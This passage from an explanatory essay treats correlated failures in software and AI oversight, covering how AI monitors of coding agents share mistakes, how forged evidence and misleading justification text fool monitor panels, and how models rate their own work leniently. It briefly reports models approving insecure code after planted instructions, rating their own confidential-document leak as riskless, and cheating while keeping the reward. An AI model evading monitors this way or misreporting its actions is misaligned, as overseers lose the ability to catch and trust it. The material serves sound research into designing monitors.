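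For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each hard input would make half of all programs fail, and no program would fail on the rest. A typical program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 25 inputs in a million. Instead, they both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 2,500 in a million, or 100 times as many. Once one program has failed, the input must be hard, so the other has a 50% chance of failing too.

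A low failure rate is therefore no evidence that programs fail independently. If anything, multiplying failure rates to estimate how often programs fail together is less suitable for programs that fail only on rare, hard inputs than for programs that fail at random.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects voting. In one hypothetical case, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. A vote among five programs cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, but if the programs failed independently, it would cut the rate more than 100,000-fold. To get below one failure in a billion runs, the designer would need 17 programs, rather than the 5 that would be enough if failures were independent.

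Majority voting can also make failure more likely. If an input defeats 60% of programs, a single program fails on it 60% of the time, a majority of three fails 65% of the time, and a majority of five fails 68% of the time. Safety monitors can avoid this problem if any one of them can block an action. Three monitors that each independently miss such a case 60% of the time would all miss it only 22% of the time, though they would also produce more false stops.

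Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same mathematics to a model that writes code and another that checks it. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the first model makes a certain kind of mistake on task *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the checker misses it:

P(mistake gets through) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss errors on the same tasks where the first model tends to make them. Ghanem suggests measuring this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the first model's mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes from an independent source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the two tend to fail together.

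Anthropic's early miss rates on real and synthetic actions give a ratio of about 3, but the two sets contained different kinds of action. A proper measurement would use the same kind of mistake in both sets, such as branch deletions by Claude and branch deletions that people wrote for the test.

### Using different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's programmers all come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989) asked what happens if the designer makes the teams work differently, for example by requiring different languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function:

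P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose half the programs written with method A fail on the same 1% of inputs, and half of those written with method B fail on a different 1%. A program from A and a program from B would never fail on the same input. Independence would predict 25 joint failures in a million inputs, so this pair would fail together less often than independent programs.

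Nobody can count on finding such a pair. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation between difficulty functions using Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative correlation in data from another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

Using different methods should help somewhat even when the correlation is positive. If two methods are equally reliable, one program from each will on average fail together less often than two programs from the same method, unless each input is as hard for one method as for the other. This result applies to systems that need only one working channel. With two-out-of-three voting, mixing methods can make the system less reliable.

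Mixing methods can also backfire if one of them is much less reliable. Suppose a strong AI monitor misses 20% of a group of hard cases that make up 1% of all dangerous actions, and catches everything else. The designer could pair it with one of three partners:

- **A copy of itself** that repeats every mistake. Both miss 20 dangerous actions in 10,000.
- **A separately built monitor** of the same strength, which finds the same cases hard but doesn't always miss the same ones. Both miss 4 in 10,000.
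- **A weaker monitor** that misses 30% of the hard cases and half of a separate group of easier ones. Both miss 6 in 10,000.

The weak monitor has the most distinctive pattern of mistakes, but adding it helps slightly less than adding a second strong monitor because it catches fewer of the cases the first monitor misses. It still helps much more than adding a copy of the first. The designer needs to know how well the second monitor does on the cases the first one misses, and its overall accuracy and diversity are only rough guides to that.

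Littlewood applies the same reasoning to hardware. Two manufacturers may make the same component but test it differently, so each removes units vulnerable to a different kind of stress. Two components from different manufacturers may then be less likely to fail together than two from the same manufacturer.

### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex, running 23 models between them. Each combination had to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, which made 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Most of the others failed to produce a usable program.

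The researchers ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs, and 27 of the programs never failed. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have been expected to fail together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429.

That ratio of 3.7 is smaller than the tenfold excess in 1986, but it understates how alike the programs were because one very bad program inflated the prediction. That program failed 10,469 times, so it would often have failed alongside others by chance, and it accounts for roughly three-quarters of the predicted 115 joint failures. (Knight and Leveson's data also had one such outlier.) The Rust programs alone had 419 joint failures, compared with about 5 expected under independence. The Pascal programs also had 419, compared with about 3 expected.

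Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same for some triangles, but if the points are nearly in a line, the circle through them can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them, which is only as wide as the distance between the two outer points.

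Using a different language or agent did little to prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 81. The mistake seems to have come from how the models understood the problem, which changing the language doesn't affect.

The researchers then tried every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence for N-version programming with coding agents.

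Much of the improvement comes from outvoting the one very bad program. Without that program, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting did much less to correct the shared mistake. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

These numbers are almost exactly what we would expect if 18 of the 48 programs had the same fault, triggered by the same 419 inputs. A random group of three would contain at least two faulty programs 31% of the time. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ is about 0.38 on those inputs and close to zero nearly everywhere else. Adding programs to the group would reduce this risk only slowly, since a group of five would still have a faulty majority about 27% of the time.

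None of the Codex programs that passed the entry tests failed on any of the million inputs. Any one of them would therefore have been safer than a random group of three, although an engineer could have known this only after the larger test. For this task, finding and fixing the shared mistake would have been more useful than adding more programs.

The experiment covers a single specification, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program. The models' training data also overlapped and may well have included material about this famous problem. A broader study supports the same conclusion. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt.

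Voting among three or five solutions achieved about 44% of the improvement expected if the solutions failed independently. When all the solutions came from the same model, the figure fell to about 25%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so asking one model to be creative is a poor substitute for using a second model. Failures also coincided more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The models tested are now well behind the best available, and stronger models tended to have more distinctive failures, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

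### Applying these results to AI monitors

The beta-factor formula applies directly to the equipment an AI monitor runs on. Servers crash and network links break at unpredictable times, and regular tests find these faults. If the agent and its monitor depend on the same power supply, an engineer can estimate β for that part of the system in the usual way.

The formula fits a model's mistakes less well. A tendency to misread "old branches" is there from the start and causes harm whenever a request triggers it. Unlike with a device that wears out, testing the monitor twice as often won't halve this risk, though testing it on new kinds of request might reveal the problem. There is also no good reason to borrow a β of 5% or 10% from industrial hardware. Those values describe how often cables, valves and sensors fail together, and two copies of a model could have a β close to 1 for misunderstandings.

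Eckhardt and Lee's theory is a better fit because it concerns mistakes triggered by particular inputs. But it treats each program as deterministic, so a program that fails on an input once will always fail on it. A language model can give different answers to the same question. This makes it partly like the pump in Littlewood's example, which may start today and fail tomorrow under the same conditions.

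Running the same monitor twice helps only if its misses vary between runs. If the monitor misses an action half the time because of randomness in its answers, two runs will both miss it a quarter of the time. If it always misses that action, a second run adds nothing. A designer can't tell these cases apart from the monitor's average accuracy, but can by rerunning the monitor several times on each action it missed.

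Changing the input slightly may also help. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight reran the programs from the 1986 study on slightly changed versions of inputs that had made them fail. Depending on the fault, the chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%. A second check of a coding agent's command could use a different summary of the conversation. That would help if an odd phrase had caused the monitor's mistake, but probably not if the monitor had misinterpreted what the user wanted.

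Measuring how often the monitor fails when the system does takes a lot of data if the target is strict. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a safety system must handle about 4,600 realistic demands without a failure to give 99% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and about 46,000 for once in 10,000. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for the most demanding uses, no feasible experiment could show that separately written programs fail independently. A "possibly perfect" channel, which is simple enough that it may have no faults, avoids some of this difficulty because its designers can argue from its design as well as from tests.

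Reactors rarely face an emergency, but a coding agent can issue thousands of commands a day, so its operators can collect real mistakes fairly quickly. To find the mistakes that the monitor missed, they still need people or a different kind of monitor to review a sample of approved actions.

Even a carefully measured failure rate for a pair of monitors applies only to the mix of inputs they usually receive. In the earlier example, two programs failed together on 0.25% of ordinary inputs, but an attacker who sent only the hard inputs would raise the rate to 25%.

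## How often different language models make the same mistakes

Designers who want a separate monitor for a coding agent often choose a model from another company, but the two models may still fail on the same cases. When five coding agent systems wrote the missile-interceptor program, many of their programs contained the same geometry mistake.

Most of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from benchmarks, in which models answer questions with known answers. Much less comes from monitoring tasks, in which a model decides whether to allow an action or raise an alarm. Benchmarks cover far more models but provide only indirect evidence about monitors.

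### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. For multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong, they counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. They used only these questions because accurate models agree on most questions simply by being correct.

On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, pairs of the 349 models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, but chance agreement was only 12.7% because most of the questions had ten options.

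Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. In the Hugging Face data, each of these factors raised agreement by about 7 percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Pairing those two models would have given a designer almost no independence.

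*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of Colombian law, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement probably occurs because one wrong option is more tempting than the others.

How much this matters for a monitor depends on how it works. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) splits shared error into two parts:

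P(same wrong answer | at least one wrong) = P(both wrong | at least one wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong)

Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It matters most for a monitor that works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's, because that monitor can still catch a mistake when its own answer is wrong in a different way. If it errs on half of the agent's mistakes and matches the agent's answer in 60% of those cases, it misses 30% of the agent's mistakes. But if a monitor can only allow or block actions and it wrongly allows a deletion, the deletion goes ahead whatever the monitor's reasoning was.

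### Judges favour models like themselves

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, counting another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it shared with them, and it overrated models from its own company the most. It underrated stronger models because it rejected their correct answers when its own were wrong. In a monitor, the first error would be a missed stop and the second a false stop.

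Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour similar models in general. They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because two models are accurate, so they subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so they would agree on about 81.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity score is about 0.46, where 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects how confident each model was.

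Nine judge models then marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Goel and colleagues calculated the similarity between judges and models from multiple-choice versions of the same 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because an accurate model tends to resemble a good judge and also deserves good marks. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, and every judge still favored models similar to itself.

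As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which makes the bias matter more. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. All of these models are now well behind the best available, and the tests were multiple-choice, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued.

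*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) studied a setup closer to monitoring, in which one model solves a problem and another decides whether to accept the solution. It found that models were too willing to accept wrong solutions from their own family. Verifiers from a different family helped more, but the benefit shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. Strong reasoning models gained the most from an outside check and the least from judging their own output.

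A monitor can also miss more of an agent's errors as the agent gets stronger, even if the two have nothing new in common. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote solutions with 15 that checked them. Weak writers often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to reject, and stronger writers made fewer of these obvious errors. A monitor's miss rate on last year's coding agent may therefore be lower than its miss rate on this year's.

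### What a larger panel adds

If one outside model shares too many of the agent's mistakes, a designer could add several more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging benchmarks. In the main one, each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared the verdict with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula then gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

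effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. Kohli could not have raised this above about 2.6 by adding more similar judges.

The judges were wrong on about 32% of items on average. At that error rate, a correlation of 0.39 means that when one judge is wrong, another is wrong about 59% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

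Choosing judges from different families made little difference. Pairs from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. Some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity doesn't seem to explain all of them. Panels of ten simulated from the people's answers were worth 4 to 6 independent votes, and the models' panel was worth only 2 on another task with fixed answers.

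Kohli's formula uses only correlations between pairs of monitors, which may not show how often the whole panel fails. Suppose three monitors each miss half of all dangerous actions, and any two of them both miss a quarter, as independent monitors would. If all three were independent, they would all miss 12.5% of the actions. But with the same individual and pairwise rates, all three could miss the same 25%, with each monitor alone missing a further 25%, or there could be no action that all three miss.

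*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for shared mistakes. On MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics, every model failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A calculation using the correlations between all pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. A simpler version of the calculation was accurate for two models but increasingly underestimated the rate of shared failure as more models were added.

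A simple model explains why. Suppose a share π of problems defeats every model, and each model independently fails on a share α of the rest. Then, for *m* models:

P(all fail) = π + (1 − π) × α^m

If π is 5% and α is 20%, one model fails on 24% of problems, three models all fail on 5.8%, and ten all fail on almost 5%. Adding models soon removes the independent failures but does not reduce π. Eckhardt and Lee explained that programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others, and that explanation applies here too.

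The estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. An error in the benchmark's answer key would also look like a failure of all 67 models. And models can fail the same problem with different wrong answers, and a monitor that compared those answers would still detect the disagreement.

The format of the question also mattered a great deal. Chen compared 52 models on multiple-choice science questions, and for each question at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, there were 10 that every model got wrong. With multiple choice, some models in a large pool can guess correctly. An allow-or-block verdict has only two options, so a large panel of monitors will often include one that blocks a dangerous action by luck. That isn't much use, because a monitor that blocks at random will also block harmless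 actions.

How a panel combines its verdicts can matter more than how many models it has. In the Colombian law study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If each monitor can block an action alone, the panel can catch a problem that only one of them spots, but it also makes more false stops. In Chen's tests, when the models were about equally good, three different models beat three attempts by the best one by about 2.7 percentage points on average.

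Some pairs of models seem to make separate mistakes. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model had a correlation of only 0.12 over 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. But in Kohli's tests, Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair, at 0.60. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.74 between their forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These results can all be right, because the model versions and tasks differ, but they don't establish whether Claude and Gemini would make independent errors on a new monitoring task.

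An average error correlation can mislead even when it covers only one task. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimated correlations separately for cases that a committee should approve and cases it should reject. Some pairs of models had more strongly correlated errors on the cases they should have rejected. A designer who tests two monitors mostly on harmless actions could therefore underestimate how often both miss a dangerous one.

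### Reviewers who read the same evidence

In these benchmarks, the questions were sound and the models made the mistakes. Monitors can also fail together when they reason correctly from the same false information.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to delete a copy of a database. A faulty monitoring service reports that nobody is using the copy. Every reviewer who relies on that report has reason to approve the deletion, whichever company made the reviewer's model. A reviewer who checked network traffic or the database's own transaction records would discover that the copy was still in use.

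He and Yu propose counting the smallest number of upstream faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If an action needs three approvals out of five, and three reviewers read the same report, this number is one. It is also one if two reviewers must both approve and rely on different services that use the same database. Adding reviewers without requiring more approvals cannot raise the number, because the original reviewers can still approve the action. To make the system more robust, the designer has to give reviewers separate evidence or change the approval rule.

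In He and Yu's simulation, an action needed two approvals out of three. Three different models reading the same corrupted evidence approved 96.8% of unsafe actions. Three copies of one model, each with separate evidence, approved 6.7%.

These figures illustrate He and Yu's argument but are not evidence for it, because the simulation didn't run any language models. He and Yu chose the probability that a corrupted source would mislead a reviewer, which was 94% for one kind of fault. Three reviewers voting on that source are then wrong about 99% of the time, which is worse than one reviewer. The comparison also left out faults that copies of the same model share, which favoured the design with three copies. He and Yu have specified a 120-task benchmark for real models but report no results from it.

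What a monitor reads also matters when nobody has corrupted anything. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested monitoring of programs written by AI agents, including programs for the video game Seaquest. Giving the monitor relations between recorded variables cut the share of failures it missed from 52% to 4% when those relations were informative about the failures. False alarms hardly changed, so the improvement didn't come from raising more alarms. Adding relations unrelated to the failures removed almost no misses.

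### Approving payments with twelve monitors

Zanolini tested the effect of shared evidence on a monitoring task with real models. Four small models, from Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba and Google, each acted as three monitors. For each model, one monitor read the supplier's invoice email, another read the company's own record of the supplier, and the third read the supplier's web portal. All twelve monitors also read the payment request and the agent's written justification. The attacks were designed either to get a fraudulent payment approved or to get a correct one blocked.

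Each reliable fraud attack fooled only the monitors that read a particular source. The test's design partly guaranteed this, since a forged invoice can reach only the monitors that read invoices. It is more informative that misleading text in the justification, which all twelve monitors read, never reliably led any of them to approve a fraud.

Blocking correct payments was much easier. Misleading text in the justification fooled as many as ten of the twelve monitors at once, across all three sources. When Zanolini hid the justification from the monitors, the effect almost disappeared.

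Monitors that read the same source tended to fail together under attack, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Whether they used the same model had almost no predictive value. Shared mistakes on ordinary payments were also a poor predictor, although the monitors made so few mistakes on these payments that there was little to measure. This is a reason not to choose monitors for an adversarial setting based only on benchmark correlations.

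Larger models still gave wrong verdicts when evidence was forged. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict in all 1,020 cases that Zanolini compared, and each was wrong exactly when its own source contained forged details. But Opus and Astra ignored the misleading text that had made the small models block correct payments, and the newer Gemini 4 Argon ignored it in all but one case.

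Zanolini then compared rules for combining the twelve verdicts. The two-source rule approves a payment only if the monitors that approve it have between them read at least two sources. The other rules count votes:

| Rule | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|
| Approvals from readers of at least two sources | 0.9% |
| Votes weighted by each monitor's past accuracy | 7.4% |
| Best fixed number of approvals | 33.2% |
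| Majority | 57.1% |

The first two rules were equally safe, each approving about 0.1% of frauds. The percentages in the table would be lower in ordinary use, because an attacker was trying to block many of the payments they cover.

Counting votes equally works badly because one forged source can produce four approvals, one from each model that reads it, so the rule must require at least five approvals to be safe. But a blocking attack may leave only two monitors approving a correct payment, which is too few for that rule. The two-source rule still allows the payment if those two monitors read different sources.

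Zanolini had also registered a stricter, worst-case test in advance. Let *A* be any set of monitors that an attack can fool into approving a fraud, and *R* any set that an attack can fool into blocking a correct payment. The test requires that *A* and *R* together never include every monitor. When the monitors in *R* are fooled into blocking a correct payment, the others still approve it. If those others are all in *A*, a fraud could receive the same approvals, and no rule could tell the two payments apart.

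The twelve monitors failed this test. One attack fooled ten of them into blocking correct payments. The other two both read the invoice, so a forged invoice could have led both to approve a fraud. The two-source rule would refuse that fraud, but it would also refuse the correct payment.

Adding a rule engine fixed this for every attack Zanolini measured. The engine was a simple program that compared the payment's details with the company's record of the supplier. Persuasive text has no effect on such a program, so under the same attack there were approvals from two sources. If the engine had checked the invoice instead, all the approvals would still have relied on one source. With the engine, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best counting rule.

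A stronger attacker might forge one record and also persuade every model to block the payment. Zanolini calculates that a designer would need three rule engines on three independent records to withstand that attack. Zanolini accepts that the models would then be unnecessary for this task. Models are useful for actions that a program can't check by comparing fields, such as sending a message or changing code.

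Separate sources are harder to find for a coding agent. A monitor can check the server's records to see whether anyone still uses a branch, but only the user's words can show whether the user wanted to delete it. Several monitors reading the same ambiguous request are much like several readers of one invoice. Zanolini's payments were also synthetic, and each source was independent and sufficient to check the payment, whereas real company records may all contain a mistake copied from the same database.

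### Choosing between a strong monitor and a separate one

A designer may have to choose between a strong monitor that shares some of the agent's weaknesses and a weaker one that doesn't. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

Let *s* be the share of the agent's dangerous errors that come from a weakness it shares with the strong monitor. The strong monitor misses 40% of those errors and 5% of the rest. The weaker, separate monitor misses 20% of both kinds. The strong monitor's overall miss rate is then:

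0.40 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s)

This equals 20% when *s* is 3/7, or about 43%. The strong monitor is the better choice if less than that share of the agent's errors come from shared weaknesses, and the separate monitor is better if more do.

The designer can also use both monitors and let either one block an action. If their misses are independent within each kind of error, the pair misses 8% of the shared errors (40% of 20%) and 1% of the rest. In the worst case, where their misses overlap as much as possible, the pair misses 20% of the shared errors and 5% of the rest.

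| Share of errors from shared weaknesses | Strong monitor misses | Separate monitor misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 20% | 2.4% | 8% |
| 43% | 20% | 20% | 4% | 11.4% |
| 60% | 26% | 20% | 5.2% | 14% |
| 100% | 40% | 20% | 8% | 20% |

Using both monitors reduces missed stops in nearly every case, but by much less if they make the same mistakes. The last row would apply to an attacker who looked for weaknesses that the agent and the strong monitor share. In the worst case, the strong monitor then adds nothing to the separate one.

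Using both monitors increases false stops. If the strong monitor wrongly stops 2% of harmless actions and the separate one 6%, together they stop 7.9% if their errors are independent, but only 6% if the separate monitor also makes every false stop the strong one makes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* points out that when failures tend to occur together, assuming independence also overestimates the chance that at least one part fails. In that case, a designer who assumes independence will expect fewer missed stops and more false stops than actually occur.

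To find out which row applies, the designer could run both monitors on a collection of the agent's real mistakes and count the ones that both miss. A hundred mistakes probably wouldn't be enough. In the 43% row, both monitors would miss about 4 of them if the misses were independent and about 11 in the worst case, and chance could hide a difference that small. Several hundred mistakes would give a much clearer answer.

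## How well a model judges its own work

The closest possible monitor for a coding agent is the agent's own model. There are four ways to use it:

- **Critique in the same context.** The agent proposes a command, and the next message asks whether the command is safe. The model still has all its earlier reasoning in front of it.
- **Critique by a fresh copy.** The same weights judge the command in a new conversation, which contains only what the operator puts there.
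- **Critique by a copy with different training.** Developers start from the same base model but train the reviewer separately, so its weights are related to the agent's but not identical.
- **A trained self-report.** Developers train the agent itself to state where it broke its instructions.

All four are likely to share gaps in the base model's knowledge. They differ in what else the reviewer has in common with the agent, such as its reasoning so far or its incentive to finish the task.

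### Correcting mistakes in reasoning

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes gave worse answers after trying.

That left open whether the models couldn't recognise their mistakes, or could but didn't. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by giving 14 open models the same mistake in two different places. In one version, the mistake was in the user's message. In the other, Tsui inserted it into the model's own answer and let the model continue. The difference gives a measure of the model's blind spot:

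blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own mistake / accuracy after the user's mistake)

For example, a model that recovers from 80% of mistakes in the user's message but only 28% of the same mistakes in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed 89% of the blind spot on average, so the models were often capable of correcting their own mistakes.

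Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In typical collections of example answers, the median answer contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that signal a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the median answers contain 30 and 170 such words. Reasoning models have little or no blind spot. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B recovered from 89% of the mistakes inserted into its answers, compared with 4.5% with reasoning off.

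Inserted mistakes are often easier to recognise than real ones. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4% to 11% of these. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

Some reported gains from self-correction are also misleading. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that, in models with up to 12 billion parameters, most of the large gains came from the second attempt putting the answer into a format the benchmark could read. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may also be harder for them to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did.

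The newest models can improve their decisions by reviewing them, but some also introduce new errors. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to choose between four designs for software that serves language models. The models could consult a simulator that predicted how each design would perform and recommended one. The researchers had put a flaw in the simulator that made its recommendation wrong in only half of the 58 problems. In a second message, they asked each model to review its choice, without saying whether it was correct.

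Each model attempted every problem three times, making 174 choices. During review, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices and changed 10 right ones to wrong, a gain of 12 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 wrong. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did much better from the start. Review mainly helped them return to good recommendations they had rejected. If they were monitors, those rejections would be false stops.

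Some of this improvement may have come from reading more of the code rather than from thinking again. GPT-5.6 Sol read the flawed part of the simulator's code in 4% of its first attempts, but had read that part in 80% of conversations by the end of the review.

### Rating its own actions

A monitor has to report an agent's mistake even if the agent quietly recovers from it, though the recovery may be enough for the user. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) asked models to audit reasoning that contained a planted error, then repeated the request with the same wrong claim copied into a message from the user, a tool or the system's stored memory.

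In 10 of 12 experiments, the copy made models significantly more likely to reject the claim explicitly, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B rejected none of 30 arithmetic errors in its own reasoning, but it rejected 87% of them when they appeared as stored memory. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, so the copies did more to expose errors than to improve answers. Part of the effect came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, which shows the model what to check.

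In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to monitoring. They had ten models write software fixes or take actions on a computer, and then rate the result for correctness or risk. Sometimes the model rated its work in the same conversation, and sometimes it rated the same work in a new one, where the work appeared in the user's message.

The models were more lenient in the same conversation, especially towards bad work. AUROC measures accuracy as the chance that a model rates a random working fix above a random broken one. GPT-5's AUROC on its own fixes was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in a follow-up message and 0.89 in the same reply as the fix. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code that they had written after reading planted instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential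 documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after leaking them itself. Letting a model reason more didn't consistently reduce the bias.

Average ratings of the code usually stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no one as the author. The bias appeared when the work was already in the model's side of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced it.

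This makes the problem easy to miss in testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes as though they were its own earlier output, its accuracy stayed at 0.99. A developer who tested a monitor on another model's work could conclude that asking the agent a follow-up question is safe. Follow-up questions also take less computation, because the server can reuse earlier results from the conversation.

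More recent models have been tested mainly for the weaker form of the bias. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, telling that model that Claude had written a transcript changed its ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism. But telling models who wrote the work had little effect in Khullar and colleagues' tests either, so this result doesn't rule out that a model is lenient towards work it produced earlier in the same conversation.

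The experiments used short, simple tasks, and the effect may differ in long sessions. But copying the action and the relevant record into a new conversation is an easy remedy. Claude Code's check reads a separate record of the session, so it should avoid much of this bias even when it falls back to the agent's own model.

### Preferring its own answers

A model can still favour its own work when judging it in a new conversation. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model favouring its own outputs over texts by people or other models. This can happen even when nothing indicates who wrote the texts, perhaps because the model's own style is familiar to it. Models used as judges also tend to favour other models that resemble them.

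Self-preference isn't always a mistake, since a strong model's answer may be the best one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compared judges' preferences with verifiable answers and found that much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate. Harmful self-preference appeared mostly on tasks that the judge got wrong. Stronger models got fewer tasks wrong, but when they did, they favored their own answers more. Reasoning at length before judging reduced harmful self-preference, although it didn't reliably reduce the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured.

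Some tests find little sign of the problem. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, judges from three companies showed no strong tendency to pass answers from their own model families. But an operator may care less about a general tendency than about the cases where the agent and its copy are both wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about Anthropic's safety testing. The evaluators came largely from the model family under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

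### Training a model to confess

The strongest case for self-report comes from OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its main answer with a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult decisions.

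During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and then confesses keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for confessing.

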